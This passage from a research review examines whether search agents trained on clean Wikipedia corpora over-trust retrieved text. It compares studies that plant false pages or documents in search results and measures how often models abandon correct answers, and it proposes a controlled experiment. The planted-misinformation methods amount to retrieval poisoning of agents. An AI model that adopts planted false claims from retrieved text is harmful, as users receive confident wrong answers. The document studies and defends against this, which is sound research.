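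In one printed case, headed "Misleading Information Filtering", a search turns up both an astronomer and a psychologist with a similar name, and WebFilter runs a second search on Wikipedia to find the right occupation. Neither page is false, so the agent is checking that it has the right person, which training on wiki-18 also rewards.

### The same model trained on Wikipedia and on the web

Comparisons from 2026 hold more of the setup fixed. Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model twice from the same checkpoint, with the same questions and settings, once with Wikipedia search and once with Google search. They tested each version with the search tool it was trained with. Average exact match on four multi-hop question sets was 38.2% with Wikipedia and 38.9% with Google. With plain GRPO in place of their own method, the figures were 36.7% and 37.2%.

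These differences are about as large as the variation Liang and colleagues found between repeated runs of similar experiments. The Google version could have benefited from both its training and its test, but gained less than a point. Three of the four question sets were built from Wikipedia, which probably explains why Google helped so much less here than on Bamboogle and SimpleQA.

*ProMMSearchAgent* separates the effect of training from the effect of the search results. In the comparison described earlier, the web-trained model led by only 1.88 points. In another experiment, the locally trained agent's queries stayed the same on 246 questions, and accuracy was 64.1% with Google's results and 56.1% with Wikipedia's. The two experiments used different questions, but they suggest that the search results matter more than where the agent trained. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that filling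 the gaps in wiki-18, a Wikipedia corpus, improved accuracy more than switching between training algorithms did.

ASearcher's local and web-trained versions had mixed results when *SearchGym* tested them on the live web, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. The web-trained version solved 40 of GAIA's 103 questions, and the local version solved 27. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of hard search questions, the local version solved 43% and the web-trained version 32%. An agent trained entirely in *SearchGym*'s simulated environment, which is cleaner than the other two agents' training environments, beat both versions on each set.

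Training on the live web seems to add little accuracy on questions with fixed answers. This is evidence against any simple claim that agents trained on a clean corpus can't cope with the web. But these experiments don't show whether web training improves judgement, because none of them recorded what the agents did when a page was wrong.

### What a test of trust would need

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) complain in *DeepDiver* that search agents are usually tested on benchmarks built only from well-structured wiki sources, and they offer 275 test questions for the live web. Harder and messier questions would help, but a test of trust also needs questions on which the retrieved pages disagree and someone has established the answer independently. One example would be a laptop's battery life, if the manufacturer's page and several affiliate sites give one figure and a laboratory has measured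 another. Another would be who holds an office that changed hands last month, if most pages still name the previous holder.

Questions that test whether an agent trusts false pages have to be chosen deliberately. If a false page misleads a credulous agent on 5% of ordinary questions, Bamboogle contains about six useful cases, and collecting 200 would take about 4,000 questions.

The test should compare the untrained model, a version trained on Wikipedia and a version trained on the web. The agents would first search freely, with a record of every page they opened, and then all answer from the same stored pages. Otherwise an agent that searches better could look like one that judges pages better. No other model should summarise the pages first, unless the test is also meant to measure the summariser.

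The safeguards described earlier apply here too: moving the same claim between sources (for example, from the laboratory's report to an affiliate site), scoring true corrections as well as false claims, and giving credit for declining to answer when the pages don't settle the question.

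## Whether the clean corpus is the cause

Search agents trained on Wikipedia accept many false claims, but Wikipedia may not be the cause. A model may have learned to believe what it reads during pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text, or during instruction tuning, when it learns to follow requests. A reward that gives no credit for expressing doubt could teach the same habit on any corpus. Small models may know too little to notice a false claim, and agents that never see who published a passage may have nothing to judge it by. Tests of models that weren't trained the way Search-R1 was, and experiments that deliberately put false text into training, help to separate these explanations.

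### General-purpose models and false search results

The 14 models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested are general-purpose and include several from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. They searched the web with their own queries to answer 418 factual questions, and another language model rewrote the results to give a plausible wrong answer. The average adoption rate was 68.0%. The average override rate, which is the share of answers a model knew but abandoned, was 56.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest override rate, at 21.3%, while GPT-5.4-nano's was 76.4%. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results.

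Yang, Song and colleagues also gave 90 of the questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases and gave up 33% to 40% of the answers they knew. The samples are small, and Sonnet 5's override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%, but none of the four comes close to reliably resisting false answers.

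This test was harsh because the rewriting removed the true answer from every result. Searching again couldn't reveal it, so a model could only compare its own memory with up to five results from real websites. A model that was 70% sure of its answer would often be right to defer to the results.

*DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the true evidence in place. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that an agent can work out from business records by two routes, though no single record states it. One task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. The records show that the answer is Brindle Components. Nie and colleagues then added one document, a short review in a trade publication that named Orison Fabrication instead.

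| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

Nie and colleagues examined one pair of GPT-5.4 runs. The model found at least one true record on every task, but with the false document present it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and gathered a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. When they skipped the search and gave the model all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. The model could evidently weigh the evidence, but it usually stopped searching before it had collected all the records. Search-R1 did much the same in the *EchoSpec* audit.

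In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a similar drop on their artificial internet. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when they put a single false article at the top of its first search results.

Agents can therefore trust retrieved text too much even if they weren't trained on a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia. A broader version of the clean-corpus explanation is still possible. These models may have learned to search with tools that nearly always returned accurate results, and developers disclose too little about that training to rule this out.

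Another experiment by Yang, Song and colleagues partly fits that broader version. They altered the numbers that a code-running tool printed for arithmetic problems. Six models repeated the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% when the user reported it. Models have presumably seen very few programs print a wrong sum, so trusting the tool would have helped in training. The instructions also told the models to use the tool, so some of this may be obedience. With search results, it mattered little whether the text came from the tool or the user. The same six models adopted 75.4% of false answers that came through the search tool and 77.4% of those in results that the user pasted in. This looks more like a general readiness to believe text in the input than something learned from searching.

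### Habits the model already had

The *EchoSpec* audit gives a rough idea of how much search training adds to deference. At eight false copies, exact-match training on wiki-18 raised Qwen2.5-7B's deference from 59% to 68%. Even if the clean corpus caused all of that increase, most of the deference was there before training.

The choice of starting model can matter more than that. The AutoRefine agent that started from an instruction-tuned model deferred 12 points more often than the one that started from the base version. This is only one pair of agents, and they may differ in other ways. Still, the difference fits the idea that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to accept retrieved text, because it rewards the model for using whatever the user supplies.

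### Model size

Model size explains a little of the difference in how far models trust retrieved text. In all five same-family pairs that can be compared in Yang, Song and colleagues' results, the larger model's adoption rate for plausible false answers was lower, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Written reasoning made a bigger difference. The versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering had adoption rates 18 to 19 points lower than the ordinary versions.

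But larger models also adopted most of the false answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, adopted 77.2%, compared with 81.4% for the 20-billion-parameter version. Small size may make the problem worse for agents like Search-R1, but *DRNoise* reports it in much more capable models too.

### Missing source information

Wiki-18 passages don't include a publisher or date, so agents may accept false claims because they can't see where a claim came from. Yang, Song and colleagues tested a remedy on six models by attaching a source label to every altered search result and telling the models to take the labels into account.

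| Label on the false results | Average adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |

Adoption differed by about one point between text labeled as coming from Wikipedia and text labeled as coming from X, a social network where anyone can post. An explicit warning of low reliability lowered adoption by only about five points. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect on average.

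The experiment probably understates how much source information can affect a model's trust in retrieved text. All the results in a search had the same label, so a model could never prefer a good source to a bad one. It could only accept the results, answer from memory, or give no answer. As the worked example showed, an agent with no idea of the answer should accept even a poor source's claim if it has to answer. The results also kept their original web domains, which may have contradicted the labels.

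Models respond more to a claim's source when they can find evidence against the claim. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved if the claim appeared in a trade review, and on 82.7% if it appeared in an official audit report. The rate fell to 54.3%, still more than half, if the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, which may explain part of the drop.

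Giving better labels to a model that has already been trained therefore has little effect. These experiments don't test whether a model would learn to use labels if they predicted errors during training.

### Rewarding correct answers despite false results

If clean training text makes models too trusting, adding false text to the training should make them less so. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this with three open models. For each of 452 questions, they prepared two fixed search transcripts, one with true results and one with altered results. They used GRPO to train each model to continue from these transcripts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

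They also tried three other training methods. In the first, the model imitated 194 successful searches with only true results. In the second, it imitated those and 64 more in which a model had resisted false results. The third used pairs of responses to the same false results and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted them. The table shows how much each method changed the adoption rate for plausible false answers, in percentage points.

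| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards for correct answers | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Imitation, true results only | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| Imitation, with examples of resistance | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| Preference pairs | −4.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 |

Training with rewards for correct answers had no detectable effect on adoption. Adoption fell for one model and rose for two, but all three changes are within the margin of error.

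The reliability of training text may still matter, because this training text was fairly reliable. Half the transcripts had only true results. In another eighth, one result was false and four were true. In another eighth, all the results gave the same plausible false answer, and in the remaining quarter the false answers were unrelated to the question or made up. So when most of the results gave a plausible answer, it was right about five times in six. By the rule from the worked example, a model should have rejected such an answer only if it was more than about 83% sure of its own.

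The reward also provided little training signal. The model attempted each question four times per transcript. If a model adopts a plausible false answer 83% of the time, as Qwen3-30B did before training, all four attempts will adopt it about 47% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no signal. Because each transcript already contained its search results, the training probably taught the model little about looking for better ones.

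Training models to imitate searches that returned only true results is close to a direct test of the effect of clean text, and the outcome differed by model. Adoption of false results rose by 12 points in GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6 in Gemma-4-31B and barely changed in Qwen3-30B. The rise in GPT-OSS-20B may reflect general damage from the training, because its accuracy with correct results also fell by 11 points. A Qwen model wrote all the training examples, which may have been a poor fit for the other two models.

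Yang, Song and colleagues also varied the amount of false text. They trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's answers, with altered results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the training examples. Adoption rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2% in all three versions. But accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, so the models were too badly damaged for much to be concluded about the effect of the false text.

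### Training on altered copies of Wikipedia

Yang, Zeng and Li had more success with EchoSpec, a training method from their paper of the same name. During training, the agent searches many altered versions of wiki-18. Some contain false claims like those in the audit, some contain true claims with the same wording, and some contain paraphrases of the true passage. In others, they edited the true passage to state a different answer, which then counted as correct. In still others, they hid the true passage, so the right response was to abstain. The agent can't tell from a claim's wording whether the claim is true, so it has to find the Wikipedia passage that settles the question.

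In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered the training questions using a note that listed the articles it needed to find. Yang, Zeng and Li kept the transcripts in which the model reached the true passage and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the passage was hidden. They discarded any transcript in which the model mentioned the note or searched for an article that nothing it had read pointed to. They then removed the notes from the remaining 3,582 transcripts and trained the smaller agent to imitate them.

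The second stage is reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the true passage and 0.25 if it hasn't. A wrong answer earns −0.1. Abstaining earns 1 when the evidence is hidden and 0 otherwise. The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the true passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answers.

After both stages, the 7-billion-parameter agent deferred on 28.9% of questions when there were eight false copies. On the Flannery question, Search-R1 had stopped at the false copies and answered 1890. The 7-billion-parameter agent went on to search for William Randolph Hearst and found 1887 in his article. The table shows the results when Yang, Zeng and Li left out parts of the method. Its figures for evidence reach cover all the questions in the audit.

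| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Deference, one copy | Deference, eight copies | Evidence reach, eight copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| Exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% |
| Both stages | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% |
| Both stages, no penalty for wrong answers | 12.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
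| Both stages, 7B model writes the demonstrations | 19.8% | 51.5% | 23.5% |

Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations left the agent as deferential as ordinary exact-match training did. How to interpret this result depends on which corpora the agent searched in that run, which *EchoSpec* doesn't state outright. They were probably the altered corpora, since the paper lists the run as the full method without its first stage. The abstention results also suggest this. In a set of runs without demonstrations, agents still abstained on 31.3% of questions with hidden evidence, even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Exact-match training on ordinary questions had reduced that figure to 1.4%, so the agents in these runs had probably been rewarded for abstaining when the evidence was hidden.

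### Why the demonstrations mattered

If that reading is right, unreliable text wasn't enough to teach the model to check. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. With eight false copies in the corpus, the untrained model answered 5.5% of the audit's questions correctly. If every training question were equally hard, only about 29% of groups of six attempts would include a correct answer. After the demonstrations, accuracy was 13.9%, and the same calculation gives 59%. The real percentages are probably lower, because correct answers tend to cluster on the easier questions.

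Training without demonstrations improved the agent's existing ability to weigh the true passage. When the agent had retrieved that passage, it deferred to eight copies on 24.5% of questions, compared with 30.8% for the untrained model. But it rarely looked for the passage, and when it hadn't retrieved it, it deferred on 84.5% of questions, compared with 69.7% for the untrained model.

The reward may have contributed to that second figure. With the published settings, an unsupported claim in the altered corpora was true about 27% of the time (15 of every 55 episodes that contained one). Repeating such a claim without finding the true passage would therefore earn, on average,

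0.27 × 0.25 − 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ −0.005,

and abstaining would earn 0. An agent that had seen only the copies had almost no incentive to decline.

This account doesn't fit the results with a single false copy in the corpus so well. The untrained model often found the true passage in that case, so the reward had plenty of checking to reinforce. Yet the agent trained without demonstrations deferred slightly more often than the untrained model here too. Perhaps it had too little training on such cases, since only about 4% of the altered training episodes contained exactly one false copy.

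The quality of the demonstrations mattered as well. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own, deference at eight copies was 51.5%. Demonstrations from the 32-billion-parameter model worked better, even though that model itself deferred on 63% of questions without the note. It could check claims when it knew which articles to look for, but it didn't normally do so. Similarly, in *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 of the 100 tasks, and instructions that warned it specifically about summaries raised it to 64 or 67. Models seem to be able to check evidence, but ordinary prompts and rewards seldom lead them to do it.

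### The corpus and the reward rule

*EchoSpec* shows that training can greatly reduce deference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, because the method changes the text, the reward and the demonstrations at once. Yang, Zeng and Li didn't report a run that began with the demonstrations and then used ordinary Wikipedia. If an agent trained that way also deferred on about 29% of questions, the altered text in the second stage would be unnecessary.

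The reward rule seems to affect abstention much more than deference. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the agent deferred about as often as before (29.3%), but its abstention rate when the evidence was hidden fell from 37.6% to 20.6%. Giving full credit for correct answers without the true passage, or removing the bonus for finding it, also made little difference to deference. The fall in abstention agrees with the maths experiment described earlier, in which models lost their willingness to say "I don't know" even though they read no retrieved text. But Yang, Zeng and Li removed these features one at a time, and each result comes from a single training run. They didn't test plain exact match on the altered corpora.

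The trained agent also didn't learn to tell good publishers from bad ones, because the passages didn't name their publishers. It learned to look for a Wikipedia article and to distrust bare claims. When Yang, Zeng and Li edited the true article to give a false answer, they rewarded the agent for repeating that answer. An agent trained this way may therefore trust Wikipedia more than it did before.

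Some of the agent's caution may also depend on how the false claims were written. At eight copies, it deferred on 19.0% of test questions when the false claims came from the model that wrote its training claims, and on 38.8% when they came from a different model. The two sets contain different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the gap arose when the agent hadn't found the true passage. In those cases, it declined twice as often when the claims came from the model that wrote its training claims (30.6% against 15.2%).

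### What the extra caution costs

On the seven standard benchmarks, the *EchoSpec* agent answered about 35 of every 100 questions correctly, got 39 wrong and declined 26. Search-R1 got 38 right and 62 wrong. With its training, the *EchoSpec* agent gave between three and four fewer correct answers and about 22 fewer wrong ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. Search-R1 was right on about 22% of the questions that the *EchoSpec* agent declined, so most of those refusals likely avoided a mistake.

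The agent was much worse at recognising when it should decline to answer. In the audit, it abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was hidden and 27.8% when it was available. It was also less willing to accept true claims. With eight copies of the true claim in the corpus, it answered about 44% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for Search-R1. Some of its resistance to false claims therefore comes from lower default trust in any claim it can't confirm.

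### The experiment still missing

None of the studies described here varies only the reliability of the training corpus and then tests the agents on sources of known quality. Zhao and colleagues come closest in design. They changed only the training corpus, but they varied its completeness and measured accuracy, which doesn't show which sources an agent trusts. The *SOAR* experiment added misleading evidence to 5% of its training samples but didn't test the agents on sources of known quality.

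A suitable experiment would use one base model, one set of questions and three versions of a corpus in which every passage names its publisher. In the first version, all the publishers are accurate. In the second, a quarter of the relevant passages are false, spread evenly across the publishers. The third has just as many false passages, but they all come from half of the publishers. Every version keeps the true passages, because removing them would also make the corpus less complete.

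If clean text causes over-trust, agents trained on either of the unreliable corpora should accept fewer false claims than agents trained on the accurate one. Agents should learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones only when trained on the corpus with identifiable bad publishers. If over-trust comes from pretraining or instruction tuning and search training does little to change it, all three agents should trust retrieved text about as much as the model did before search training. Repeating the runs with a penalty for wrong answers would test whether the reward rule contributes to over-trust, and hiding the publishers' names would test whether missing source information does.

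The test should use publishers that didn't appear in training, because an agent could otherwise do well by memorising a list of unreliable publishers, which would be useless on the web. Shah and Ozgur's artificial internet would suit this. It has 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Each website has a credibility score, and 43% of the scores are set low. The websites belong to four separately generated worlds, and researchers can generate more, so an agent could train in some worlds and be tested in others.

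An easier first step would be to compare the two released versions of ASearcher, one trained on local Wikipedia and the other on the live web. Rousseau and colleagues tested only the local version with *DeepStress*. Testing both would show whether the web-trained version relies less on disreputable sources, but not why, because the web differs from Wikipedia in coverage and format as well as reliability.

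The full experiment would be practical to run. One complete *EchoSpec* training run takes about two hours on four graphics processors, plus a fifth for the search tool. Testing three corpora with two reward rules, and repeating each combination three times, would take 18 runs, or about 36 hours. The repetitions are important because deference at eight copies varied by about 4.5 points between training runs of the same method. The test set also needs to be large. To measure a difference of 5 points between two agents, each would have to answer about 740 questions correctly on the clean corpus, and the untrained model in the *EchoSpec* audit answered only about 200 correctly.

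It would also help to start half the runs from a model that has already seen demonstrations of checking claims. Without those demonstrations, agents trained on unreliable text might stay as trusting as before only because they checked claims too rarely for the reward to have any effect.
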